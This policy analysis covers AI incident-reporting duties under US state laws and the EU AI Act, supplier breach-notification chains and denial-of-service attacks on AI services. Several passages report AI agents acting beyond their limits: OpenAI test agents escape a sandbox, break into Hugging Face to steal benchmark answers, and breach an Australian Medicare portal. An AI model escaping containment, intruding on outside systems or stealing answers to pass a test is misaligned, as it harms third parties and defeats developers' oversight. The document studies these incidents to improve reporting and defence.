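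The AI Act (European Union, 2024) requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A Code of Practice from July 2025 sets deadlines for these reports. Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies that follow it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, and Meta refused.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
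|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations | Same | Same | Models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ calculations |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or a reasonable belief | 72 hours from a reasonable belief | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
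| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | Same | Same | No separate deadline |
| First report | Date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, whether it involved internal use of a model | Same | Date, why the incident qualifies, a short description | Dates, harm and victims, chain of events, the model and its role, the company's response, advice to the authorities |
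| Confidentiality | Exempt from public records requests; anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | Same, with summaries from 2028 | Same, with summaries from 2029 | The authorities must protect confidential information |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

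Very few companies train models of this size. Fireworks AI, Notion and the other services whose breaches are described earlier mostly run or use models that others trained, so these laws probably don't apply to them. A provider like Plover would also be exempt unless it had trained a model this large itself. The state penalties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so a smaller company that trains a model above the threshold has to report but faces no fine under these laws if it doesn't.

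New York's shorter deadline was a late change. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that the governor had proposed California's terms, with 15 days to report and no duty until an incident had definitely happened. Legislators got the deadline cut to 72 hours and extended the duty to cases where a company reasonably believes an incident has happened. The extended duty may matter more than the shorter deadline, because a company in California that only suspects an incident has no deadline, which gives it a reason not to look too closely.

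### What counts as an incident

The three states use the same definition. A "critical safety incident" is any of the following:

- Somebody gets unauthorized access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

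A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

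The European Union's definition has a lower threshold, since a single death is enough to meet it. Under *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a violation of laws that protect fundamental rights.

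However, that definition refers to AI systems, meaning finished products such as chatbots, while OpenAI's reporting duty concerns the models inside them, a contradiction that *AI Act incident notification* points out. The European Commission's draft reporting guidance (2025) does not resolve this contradiction. It covers "high-risk" systems, such as software for screening job applicants, but not general-purpose models. The Code is therefore the most detailed guide available for a company like OpenAI. Its deadlines start when a company becomes aware that its model was involved in an incident.

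| What the model's involvement led to | First report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft of weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a violation of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

A company gets twice as long to report a death as a cyberattack, presumably because an attack can spread to other victims while the company is writing its report, and because it can take longer to work out whether a chatbot contributed to someone's death. In each case, a suspicion "with reasonable likelihood" is enough to trigger the duty to report. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. It can leave the root-cause analysis for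 these later reports.

### Three attacks under each law

Suppose Plover has grown into a company with a billion dollars in revenue and its own frontier model, and has signed the Code. The table shows what it would have to report after three different attacks.

| Attack | Three state AI laws | EU Code | General laws that may apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief copies 40,000 chat transcripts with a supplier's password | No | Probably not | GDPR and other data breach laws |
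| A DDoS attack takes the chatbot offline for a day | No | Probably not | NIS2 |
| A thief copies the model's weights, and nobody is hurt | No | Yes, within 5 days | US securities rule, if Plover is listed and the theft is material |

The theft of the transcripts falls outside the state definition because the thief took no weights and the theft was not a catastrophe. It falls outside the EU Code's reporting requirement because Plover's model played no part in it. If the thief had instead hidden instructions in a web page and got the chatbot to send out the same customer data, the model's involvement would have led directly to a breach, and Plover would have had to report it within five days if it was serious.

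The answer is similar for the DDoS attack, because the model is only the target and a day offline is usually reversible. The answer could change if a hospital relied on the chatbot and a patient died during the outage, because an incident affecting an AI system would then have led indirectly to a death.

The stolen weights are the most surprising case. Plover can't usefully recover them, since the thief can make copies, remove the safety training and run the model for years. By the time somebody is injured, a report to California would be far too late to help. The state could still penalize a large developer for failing to follow the security practices in its published safety framework, but somebody would first have to discover the theft.

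SB 53's chapter on whistleblowers has a broader definition, under which the theft of weights counts if it causes "damage to, or loss of, property". That definition helps determine which employees are protected when they report dangers or violations, but it doesn't require the company to report anything more.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July 2026 without knowing whose agents had carried it out. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that the agents were its own.

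*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes what happened during an internal OpenAI test of how well the company's models could attack computer systems. The agents in the test ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model. Researchers had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking and had confined the agents to a sandbox, an isolated environment without internet access.

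The agents were supposed to solve exercises from a benchmark called ExploitGym. Instead, they found a previously unknown vulnerability and used it to escape the sandbox and reach the internet. Then they broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers. As far as is known, nobody had instructed them to do any of this.

In the five days between the two announcements, companies that read Hugging Face's account could not tell whether a criminal was about to send similar agents after them. OpenAI's explanation settled that question, but Arnold and Llerena list many others that were still open in late July, such as how OpenAI detected the breach, how long that took, how soon it alerted the companies affected, and whether it had seen warning signs in earlier tests. Without those answers, an outsider can't tell whether OpenAI reacted within hours or overlooked the escape until Hugging Face went public.

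### Whether OpenAI had to report it

Arnold and Llerena say the state laws arguably didn't require OpenAI to report the breach to anyone. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require bodily injury or damage on a huge scale, and the breach caused neither. The fourth kind, deception of the developer, has several conditions that must all be met.

The agents may have deceived OpenAI by trying to pass its test with stolen answers, or they may have used every available means to solve the task without hiding anything. The exception for tests designed to provoke deception probably doesn't apply, because OpenAI was testing hacking skills in a closed environment and had not planned for an attack on a real company. Arnold and Llerena consider the last condition, a materially increased catastrophic risk, the hardest to meet. The financial damage was limited, and almost any improvement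 in a model's abilities increases the harm it could do in the wrong circumstances.

They may concede too much on that last point. The definition of catastrophic risk lists three kinds of conduct, and OpenAI's agents did two of them: a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and an escape from the developer's control. California could argue that the breach made a much larger attack of the same kind look more likely. Deception seems the bigger obstacle. An agent that openly takes a forbidden route has disobeyed its developer but not deceived it, and the public accounts in July didn't show whether the agents had concealed anything.

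Only California's law was in force in July. If it applied, OpenAI had 15 days from discovering the incident to file a confidential report containing a date, a reason, a short description and a note that the models were in internal use. The practical stakes were small because OpenAI voluntarily published about as much information.

The EU's rules were more likely to cover the case. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) considers the breach reportable under the AI Act but warns that future ones may not be. Under the Code, OpenAI had five days to report the breach after learning that its models were involved. If it made the connection only when Hugging Face published its account on 16 July, the deadline was 21 July, the day of OpenAI's own announcement. If OpenAI's monitoring had caught the escape earlier, the deadline was earlier too.

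The Act may not cover incidents involving a model that has not yet been released. It mainly regulates models on the EU market, although its introductory text refers to incidents caused by "the development or use of the model". A company whose unreleased model escaped during testing could dispute whether it had any duty to report.

OpenAI filed a report under the Act for one incident, perhaps without having to, according to *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026). But it filed no formal report for another incident, known as "RubyGems", as a Commission spokesperson confirmed, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The AI Office already knew about that incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv notes that the Act isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before it has to be reported.

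The AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. By mid-October it had sent formal requests for information to OpenAI, about Hugging Face, and to Anthropic, about a model that had gained access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, says the office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some lawyers dispute that the Act covers these cases. Still, the office's power to ask follow-up questions is an advantage over SB 53, which lets California's emergency office review the reports it receives but gives it no power to demand more information.

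### What a provider owes a victim it has harmed

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. "Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach" (Information Age, November 2026) reports that the Australian government didn't hear about it until September. The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

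If OpenAI had reported the breach promptly under any of the four AI laws, the Australian government might still not have heard about it. Under each law, developers report to their own regulators. Neither California nor New York has to pass reports on, though California may send them to its legislature, its governor, the federal government or other state agencies, and New York may send them to "other governmental entities", which could conceivably include a foreign government.

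General data breach laws don't fill this gap well. They mostly require the organisation that holds the data to warn people, which it can't do until it knows about the break-in. The intruder usually doesn't want to tell it, but here the intruder was software run by a large company with a security team, a legal department and logs of what its agents did.

The three months could mean that OpenAI was slow to discover the breach, slow to tell the government, or both. If OpenAI found out only in September, it needs better monitoring of its agents. If it knew in June, it withheld information that the owner of a health portal needed to fix the flaw and check for other intruders. OpenAI tells outsiders who discover an incident affecting OpenAI's systems to report it "immediately" and unconditionally. It seems reasonable to expect OpenAI to do the same when its own agent breaks into another organisation's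 systems.

A reasonable rule would require a provider to warn the victim within 24 hours of finding good evidence that one of its models had entered the victim's systems without permission. The first message could be short, giving the times of the intrusion, the systems involved, the internet addresses the model used, whether the model might still have access, and the name of an engineer who can answer questions. As soon as the provider knows how the model got in, it should tell the victim, because a criminal could use the same weakness. It should also hand over the relevant logs without first asking for a confidentiality agreement. The victim may have 72 hours to report to its own regulator and can't describe the damage without the logs.

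The files the agent copied are now on the provider's servers. The provider should restrict access to them and let the victim decide when to delete them, because they are both stolen data and the best evidence of what was stolen.

Company lawyers will object that such a notice to the victim amounts to a confession, since breaking into a computer is a crime in most countries and the victim may sue. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission does not consider a report to regulators an admission of wrongdoing, though it remains to be seen whether this holds in practice. A notice to a victim could include the same statement. This wouldn't prevent a lawsuit, but a victim would have stronger reasons to sue if it learned of the break-in three months later.

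Victims can't rely on the state AI laws for compensation and would have to sue under other laws. In all three states, only the attorney general can seek penalties for failing to report, and New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits under their acts. A provider that wanted to be fair could offer to pay for the victim's investigation and repairs, because the victim had no say in whether the test took place.

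### Proposals for wider reporting

Arnold and Llerena want laws to require reports of model theft and loss of control even when nobody is hurt. More generally, they want companies to report events likely to change what the government or public believes about the risks, such as unexpected behaviour, advanced abilities in biology or hacking, and security failures. Agencies should, in their view, be able to adjust the definition of a reportable event over time, demand details and investigate. They point out that current laws require a company to establish several disputed facts before it reports, even though reports are meant to help establish those facts.

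New York already allows for some of this. The state office that will receive the reports may write rules, and may consider requiring more information after a critical safety incident.

In a brief, the Frontier Model Forum warns against defining incidents too broadly. It predicts that too many reports would hide the serious ones, and that companies would interpret vague terms differently, so nobody could compare their figures. The Forum would keep the sharing of near misses and early warning signs voluntary.

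The prediction about volume is plausible. If an emergency office received all of the tens of thousands of episodes under investigation in September, it would not find the next Medicare breach among them. "Likely to change what the government believes" is also a poor legal test, because a company can't easily know what the government believes.

But voluntary sharing is a weak alternative. The Forum has tried out its sharing agreement among six companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI). Neither Hugging Face nor the Australian government is included. The Forum's argument for precision is also compatible with a much wider duty than the states' laws impose now. The states' current test, which involves deception and materially increased risk, is narrow but not at all precise. A law could instead require a report whenever a model enters someone else's computer system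 without permission, or whenever somebody outside the company has copied the weights. Both tests are precise, and an engineer could apply either from the logs.

### The case for 24 hours

All three states already have a 24-hour reporting rule for imminent danger to life. A broader rule would also cover any theft of model weights and any break-in by a company's own model, and would require reports to an authority as well as to the victim.

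None of the four laws requires a root cause in the first report. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* explains that the EU's separate rules for high-risk systems explicitly allow the first report to be incomplete. The Forum's complaint that early deadlines produce unreliable reports about causes is therefore a weak objection to a notice that contains only a date, a description and a contact.

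Arnold and Llerena want much wider reporting, but they would give companies more time to report events like the Hugging Face breach, so that staff can concentrate on stopping the damage. Where even a quick report would get in the way, they suggest a simple notice first and the details after the company has resolved the incident. Less urgent findings could go into periodic reports, with the companies' names removed.

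Deciding whether the law applies often takes up much of the first day. Under the states' present definition, OpenAI's lawyers could have spent a week deciding whether its agents had deceived anyone. With that definition, a 24-hour deadline would mostly produce needless precautionary reports or no reports at all. The deadline would work much better with the two tests that an engineer can apply. Requiring a short notice within 24 hours seems justified for thefts of weights and break-ins by models, because the thief may still be copying files and the victim's system may still be vulnerable. Near misses inside a company's own test environment can wait for a monthly or quarterly summary.

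A fast report is useful only if somebody can act on it, and the Forum warns that a duty to report doesn't create the capacity to respond. This may be its strongest point, because a state emergency office is unlikely to have specialists on duty who can trace a stolen model. Arnold and Llerena want states to share what they learn with allied countries and with the federal government, which has more expertise in national security. They also want the government to be able to warn companies with the same vulnerability.

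A national system could reduce some of the duplication. All three state laws let a developer meet the reporting duty by following a federal standard that the state has recognised as at least as strict. New York would still want copies of the reports. Illinois would accept a federal standard only if it also required independent audits, including audits of how companies report incidents.

In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group ARI objects that California has no systematic way to check whether companies comply with its law, and has to depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, which would address this weakness. However, the Illinois law's section on audits covers a company's safety framework and public disclosures, while the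 duty to report incidents is in a separate section. An auditor would check whether the company followed its own plan for identifying and responding to incidents, but wouldn't necessarily search its logs for break-ins it had failed to report.

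## Who tells whom when the breach is at a supplier?

The intruder at Plover got in with a password stolen from the analytics firm, and real intruders have also reached data about OpenAI's and Notion's customers through suppliers. A supplier is often the first to know about such a breach, but it usually has no duty to tell the people whose data it lost. It tells the company that hired it, which tells its own customers, and so on until the news reaches a user. Each company takes time to check what it has heard.

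### Who answers for which data

In data protection law, a controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. Plover is the controller of the chats from its own app because it decides how long to keep them and whether to train on them. It is a processor of the chats from the travel agency's booking site, because the agency decides what the chatbot is for and Plover processes the chats on the agency's instructions. The analytics firm is Plover's processor for the app's chats. For the agency's chats, it is a sub-processor, meaning a processor hired by another processor.

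After a breach at the analytics firm, the GDPR requires the firm to tell Plover, and Plover to tell the agency, "without undue delay". Only a controller has to report to the regulator within 72 hours and warn people at high risk. Plover is the controller for its own app, so it has to warn the app's users itself, but the user who typed her passport number into the booking site depends on the agency to warn her.

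AI companies make the same distinction in their terms. Anthropic's help page *How do I view and sign your Data Processing Addendum (DPA)?* explains that its data processing terms apply to its commercial products, such as the Claude API, but not to consumer products such as Claude Pro. Someone who uses Claude through another company's platform comes under that company's terms. ConductAtlas, a service that monitors such documents, interprets Fireworks AI's privacy policy as leaving Fireworks's customers to inform end users.

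### What the contracts promise

A data processing addendum is the part of a contract that covers personal data a provider handles for a business customer. The table compares the breach clauses in OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025), Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025) and Google's *Cloud Data Processing Addendum (Customers)*.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
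| Time limit, from awareness | "Without undue delay" | Without undue delay, and within 48 hours | "Promptly and without undue delay" |
| Contents of the notice | No list | Where reasonably possible, the kinds and approximate numbers of people and records, likely consequences, countermeasures | What happened, which of the customer's resources it affected, countermeasures, advice, a contact |
| Whose breach counts | OpenAI's, its sub-processors' and that of anyone else acting for it | A breach of "Anthropic's security" | A breach of "Google's security", on systems Google manages or controls |
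| Passing the notice on | Silent | Silent | A customer that is itself a processor must forward it promptly |
| Admission of fault | Silent | A notice is not an admission | A notice is not an admission |
| Public statements | Silent | Silent | Silent |

NVIDIA, which hosts models in its cloud, promises notice "commensurate with applicable laws and regulations". That promise is only as specific as the law, and the GDPR does not give processors a deadline in hours.

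Anthropic's 48-hour limit is the most useful of these because a customer can plan around it. ConductAtlas' *Security Measures and Breach Notification* points out that OpenAI's wording leaves customers unsure how quickly they will be notified, and advises them to count their own 72 hours from when they receive OpenAI's notice. On that reading, the customer still has its full 72 hours if OpenAI's notice is slow, and the whole delay falls on the user.

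The definition of a breach matters as much as the deadline for reporting it. If an attacker breaks into one of Anthropic's suppliers, Anthropic could argue that nobody breached "Anthropic's security" and that the 48-hour limit doesn't apply. It would still have to notify customers under the GDPR, and it accepts the same liability for its suppliers' failures as for its own, but the customer would lose the fixed deadline. OpenAI's definition clearly includes suppliers but comes with no deadline in hours, so a customer would do best with OpenAI's definition and Anthropic's deadline.

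Anthropic's clause also covers only personal data that customers submit through its services. When Cathedral got into Anthropic's sales and administrative systems in October 2026, business customers heard about it 28 days after Anthropic noticed. Those customers may not be able to rely on the 48-hour promise, because contact details and spending figures in a sales system are largely Anthropic's own business records.

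Anthropic's list of what a breach notice will contain closely matches what a customer has to tell its regulator. Google's list is more practical, since it includes advice and someone to call, but it leaves out the number of people affected. Google also accepts no obligation to search customers' data for information that triggers particular laws. That is reasonable for a company that shouldn't be reading its customers' files, but a travel agency, for example, would have to find the passport numbers itself. Google commits to sending what it knows first and the rest as it becomes available.

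None of the three clauses specifies who may speak publicly. A customer that audits its supplier after a breach may not be free to publish the results. OpenAI treats them as its own confidential information, and Anthropic lets customers use them only to satisfy regulators' audit requirements or to confirm that Anthropic is complying with the addendum.

### How a user can wait 16 days without a missed deadline

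Suppose nobody offers Plover's transcripts for sale and the analytics firm discovers the theft itself. Plover's contract with the travel agency, like OpenAI's terms, requires notice "without undue delay".

| Day | What happens | Fixed deadline that starts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The analytics firm notices a strange login | None |
| 10 | The firm confirms that someone copied transcripts, and tells Plover | Plover's 72 hours to report the breach of its app's chats |
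| 13 | Plover reports to the regulator, warns its app's users, and tells the agency which transcripts came from the booking site | The agency's 72 hours |
| 16 | The agency reports to the regulator and warns the user who typed in her passport number | None |

The user hears 16 days after the strange login and three days after users of Plover's own app do, although the thief took all their chats at the same time. A regulator might well decide that the analytics firm's ten-day investigation took too long. But no law sets the firm a deadline in hours, and it can argue that it needed all ten days to be sure.

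If Plover had promised the agency notice within 48 hours, the agency would have heard on day 12 and the user on day 15, only one day sooner. A 48-hour limit on the analytics firm would change nothing if it ran from confirmation, but if it ran from the strange login, Plover would hear by day 2 instead of day 10.

### Mixpanel and OpenAI, November 2025

OpenAI used Mixpanel to analyse how people used the website where developers manage their OpenAI accounts, according to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025).

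| Date | Event | Days since Mixpanel knew |
|---|---|---|
| 9 November 2025 | Mixpanel becomes aware that an attacker has exported a dataset | 0 |
| Date not given | Mixpanel tells OpenAI that it is investigating | |
| 25 November | Mixpanel gives OpenAI the dataset | 16 |
| 26 November | OpenAI publishes an account while it notifies users | 17 |
| 19 December | OpenAI widens its description of who was affected | 40 |

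The dataset may have included names, email addresses, approximate locations, account IDs, and details of users' browsers and referring websites. OpenAI collected this information for its own purposes, so it was probably the controller. Its 72 hours to report to European regulators would have started on 25 November at the latest. They could have started earlier if Mixpanel's first message already contained good evidence that OpenAI's users were in the dataset, but outsiders can't check this without a date for that message.

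OpenAI acted quickly once it had the dataset. Mixpanel spent 16 of the 17 days before publication investigating or preparing the dataset, so a stricter deadline for OpenAI to act on it could have saved at most a day. A provisional warning before the dataset was ready could have saved much more time.

OpenAI's first public account described the people affected as API users. In December it added that the breach had also affected a limited number of ChatGPT users, who had submitted help centre tickets or logged in to the developer website. OpenAI had identified and notified these users at the same time as everyone else, so the change corrected only the public description.

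The error could still have done some harm. OpenAI had warned readers to expect convincing fake emails. A ChatGPT user who received a genuine notice and checked it against OpenAI's public statement would have read that the breach affected API users, and might sensibly have deleted the email. The statement went uncorrected for 23 days. A provider can prevent this by checking its statement against the mailing list before publishing.

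OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel and started wider security reviews of its suppliers. Like Notion after the Fireworks breaches, OpenAI stressed that the attacker had not breached its own systems. Such a statement helps users decide whether to change their passwords, but it doesn't relieve either company of its duty to notify.

### Fireworks and its customers, October 2026

The second Fireworks breach began at one of Fireworks's own suppliers, a cloud company that hosted its development machines. Most of the following dates come from Notion and from *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026), in which a security engineer combined the companies' statements into a single timeline.

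| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 October | Fireworks discovers that someone is misusing its internal credentials |
| 7 October | An intruder uses compromised credentials to access Uber's data |
| 9 October | Uber hears from its supplier and cuts the connection; Fireworks publishes its first bulletin |
| 23 October | The cloud company has a security incident |
| 24 October | An intruder uses it to reach Fireworks's development machines, and Fireworks detects this |
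| 29 October | A tampered extension appears in Cursor's software marketplace for about 11 hours |
| 2 November | Fireworks tells Notion about a small dataset, which turns out to be test material |
| 3 November | Notion disconnects from Fireworks |
| 4 November | Notion deletes its data from Fireworks's systems |
| 6 November | Fireworks tells Notion that customers' data may be involved |
| 8 November | Fireworks confirms which dataset the intruders accessed |
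| 9 November | Notion writes to affected customers; Fireworks updates its bulletin |
| 10 November | Uber files notices with state attorneys general |

Uber, Cursor and Notion each trace their incident to Fireworks, but David cautions that no public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused all three.

Uber had built a cloud storage area for Fireworks to use. The intruder logged in with the supplier's valid credentials and read drivers' licence data without triggering Uber's alerts. According to the timeline, this happened a day after Fireworks discovered the misuse. A warning on 6 October might have let Uber close the connection before it lost anything. Fireworks may not have known yet that Uber was at risk. It told Uber within three days, which was fairly fast by the standards of these cases but still two days after the theft.

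Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had given its supplier Fireworks a key to a store of records from its coding agents. Some contained passwords or similar credentials that nobody had removed. David reports that these credentials led to the tampered version of an extension for Anthropic's Claude Code. The breach at Fireworks had therefore put Cursor's users at risk of installing malicious software. They needed a warning within hours, even if Fireworks was still investigating.

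Fireworks first reported no evidence that the first intruder had accessed customers' models or datasets. A month later, its investigation found that the intruder had reached datasets and unfinished models in a limited set of accounts. The first statement may have been accurate when Fireworks made it, but a customer who took "no evidence" to mean that no data had been accessed would have stopped investigating too soon.

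Notion told its customers about the breach 16 days after the second intrusion, but only one day after Fireworks confirmed what the intruders had accessed. In the Mixpanel breach, the company closer to the users also took only a day once it had the facts. Notion could have sent a provisional warning on 6 November, when it first heard that customers' data might be involved. A warning to everyone would have been a false alarm for more than 99% of Notion's workspaces, but it could have been a single line advising administrators to replace any API keys that staff had pasted into Notion's AI.

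Deleting the data at Fireworks on 4 November stopped anyone from stealing it later, but it could also have destroyed the best record of what the intruders had seen. At the time, Notion still believed the incident involved only test data. Fireworks was able to provide a copy of the affected dataset four days later.

The notices of 9 November went to companies that use Notion, which could then tell the people who had typed the chats. According to KIberblick's *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet* (2026), the owner of a workspace could download a list of affected members, with the number of entries for each. Owners with a verified web domain could also download the chats, with possible passwords flagged. Other owners could send members a link to view their own chats. Comments on the forum Hacker News suggest that Notion didn't notify members automatically, so an employee whose administrator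 ignored the email might never have heard about the breach.

If the chats contained personal data, the employer was also likely to be a controller with its own 72-hour deadline, which ended on 12 November. By then it had to find the email, download the chats, and decide whether the breach put anyone at risk. Some of the people affected may not have a Notion account. For example, an employee might have pasted in a client's draft contract, and only the employer would know how to reach the client.

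### What a contract can fix

First, a supplier should have to send a provisional notice within 24 hours of finding credible signs of an intrusion that could affect the customer, without waiting to confirm that anyone took data. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, has a suitable definition of an incident in its *Data Processing Agreement*. It covers anything that compromises personal data or the safeguards around it, so a stolen password would be enough to trigger a notice.

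In the Plover example, such a clause at both links would get a warning to the agency by day 2 instead of day 13. If the analytics firm also had to send its findings to Plover and the agency at the same time, the agency could start its own work on day 10. Even if that work still took three days, the agency's users would hear on day 13.

A small company can pass on a warning quickly. Vercel, which hosts websites and apps, announced a breach on 19 April 2026. Two days later, AI Stats' *Security Notice* (2026) told customers of the small AI service that the company had replaced its internal credentials and had no evidence of access to their data. The notice also recommended that customers replace their API keys as a precaution.

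Provisional notices can needlessly alarm more people at each step down the supply chain. Fireworks has more than 10,000 customers. If it warned all of them about a suspicious login, and each warned 100 of its own customers, a million people would receive a message about what might be a false alarm. Provisional notices should therefore go to companies that can cancel a key or cut a connection. Users should get one only if they can do something useful in response, such as replacing a password.

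Suppliers may also worry that an early notice will count against them in court. Anthropic and Google state that a notice is not an admission of fault, which is an easy way to reduce that worry, and OpenAI could add a similar statement.

Contracts can also help customers learn which suppliers handle their data. OpenAI gives business customers 30 days to object to a new sub-processor, up from 15 in OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum* (2024). But it may announce the change in a blog post, and it promises emails only to customers who have signed up for them. Anthropic allows 15 days and treats silence as consent. Sub-processor lists usually cover only suppliers that handle customers' data on the provider's instructions, so they might omit a company like Mixpanel, which analysed OpenAI's own account data. A better list would include every supplier that holds personal data, with a description of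 what each one holds. Notion's users, for example, would have learned far more from the entry "Fireworks (classifies your chats)" than from the name alone.

The contract should let each company tell its own customers what happened and name the supplier, without asking the supplier's permission. The supplier should warn customers before naming them in public. Fireworks's bulletin of 9 November didn't mention Notion, according to KIberblick, but Claims Journal carried a Bloomberg report in which a spokesperson named Notion and Cursor. Both companies presumably knew about the breach by then, but in another case a customer could learn of a breach from the news.

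### What a contract can't fix

Fireworks promised in its contract with Notion not to keep Notion's data, but the chats were still stolen. According to KIberblick, Notion learned during the investigation that "data was retained from the Fireworks endpoints that we used". Fireworks maintains that its service for running models keeps no data by default. Customers can ask for proof of deletion or test whether old data is still there, but few have the staff to do this for every supplier.

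Notion's "zero data retention" commitment to large customers also had a gap. It covered requests to model companies, but not features such as Insights, which required Notion itself to store the chats. An administrator could reasonably have taken the phrase to mean that there were no transcripts to steal.

A deadline also can't make a supplier notice an intruder sooner. If the analytics firm overlooks the strange login for two months, a 24-hour clause only limits the delay after that. The user has no contract with the firm, so she can't negotiate its deadlines. OpenAI and Anthropic both limit the compensation that companies owe each other for a breach, and that compensation doesn't go to her.

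Giving suppliers less data is more reliable, because nobody has to be warned about data a supplier never had. David advises companies to send the minimum, restrict what each supplier's key can access and where it can be used from, and practise cutting off a supplier's access. Plover could use software to remove passport numbers and API keys from transcripts before sending them to the analytics firm, which doesn't need those details to count how often people ask about refunds. The software would miss some.

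## What should be reported about a denial-of-service attack?

A denial-of-service attack makes an AI service unusable by exhausting its capacity, and the attacker doesn't need to take any data. It is called a distributed attack, or DDoS, when the traffic comes from many machines. Users notice at once that the service is down, but they can't see why, and the provider's engineers may not know either for the first few hours. The provider should report the loss of service immediately and call it an attack only when it has evidence of one.

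### Two kinds of flood

In one kind of flood, the attacker fills the network connection with so much data that genuine requests can't get through. The data needn't mean anything. In a reflection attack, for instance, the attacker poses as the victim and sends small queries to public servers, which send much larger replies to the victim. Filtering companies can discard most of this traffic because chatbot users have no reason to send it.

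The other kind consists of valid-looking requests that load a page or submit a prompt, as a user would, so the filter has to distinguish genuine senders from attackers.

AI services are especially exposed to the second kind because some requests take far more computing than others. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and every token takes time on expensive chips. A question with a one-line answer and a demand for a very long essay each count as one request, but the essay can take hundreds of times as much computing.

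Suppose that Plover normally receives 1,000 requests a second and that the average answer is 300 tokens long.

| | Requests per second | Tokens per answer | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | 1,000 | 300 | 300,000 |
| Attacker | 50 | 6,000 | 300,000 |
| Total | 1,050 | | 600,000 |

The number of requests has risen by 5%, but the load has doubled. If an attacker's answers are 20 times as long as the average, the attacker needs only a twentieth of the normal number of requests to double the load. If Plover can handle 20% more than its normal load, ten such requests a second will use up that margin. (This ignores the cost of reading prompts and the savings from processing several requests together.)

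A monitor that counts requests would barely register this attack. Plover should count tokens instead, cap answer length and give each account a token budget. Budgets help less against an attacker with many accounts. The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026) reports that OpenAI linked more than 15,000 accounts to one coordinated campaign. Its aim was to copy the model by distillation, so it was not a denial-of-service attack, despite the headline. But 15,000 accounts could produce Plover's 50 extra requests a second if each sent one every five minutes, which is slower than many people chat.

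Charging per token deters attackers who would have to pay, but not those using a stolen API key. Free chatbots don't have this protection.

### Why attacks look like faults

Attacks, genuine demand and internal faults all produce slow answers, failed logins and error messages. Even a specific error message can mislead. Error code 429 normally means that a customer has sent too many requests. On 2 June 2026, customers of OpenAI's coding tool Codex received it for valid requests, and could easily have suspected that someone had stolen their key. OpenAI (2026) later explained that a configuration change had made one of its internal services connect repeatedly to a shared system, using up capacity. This caused the system that enforces request limits to fail and reject the requests.

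Engineers can also mistake users for attackers. According to The Stack, ChatGPT was so popular at its launch that OpenAI's engineers thought the genuine traffic was a DDoS attack.

Automatic defences make the same mistake. On 23 July 2026 a supplier's maintenance system removed network routes that carried OpenAI's traffic, and ChatGPT and the API began to fail. Service had started to recover after about three and a half hours when the supplier's automatic DDoS protection came on and dropped traffic across more regions. That caused a second wave of failures, and full recovery took another three hours. OpenAI (2026) mentions no attack. The activation of DDoS protection is therefore poor evidence of an attack.

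Engineers can compare several kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | Attack | Genuine demand | Internal fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming traffic | Jumps suddenly, often from places with few customers | Rises after a launch or news story | Normal at first, then rises as apps retry failed requests |
| Requests | Nearly identical, or unusually expensive | As varied as usual | As varied as usual |
| Accounts | Many new or long-idle accounts acting in step | New accounts that behave like other users | The usual ones |
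| Recent changes | None that explains the failure | Perhaps a new product | Often an update just before the failure |
| What restores service | Blocking the suspicious senders | Adding capacity | Undoing the change |

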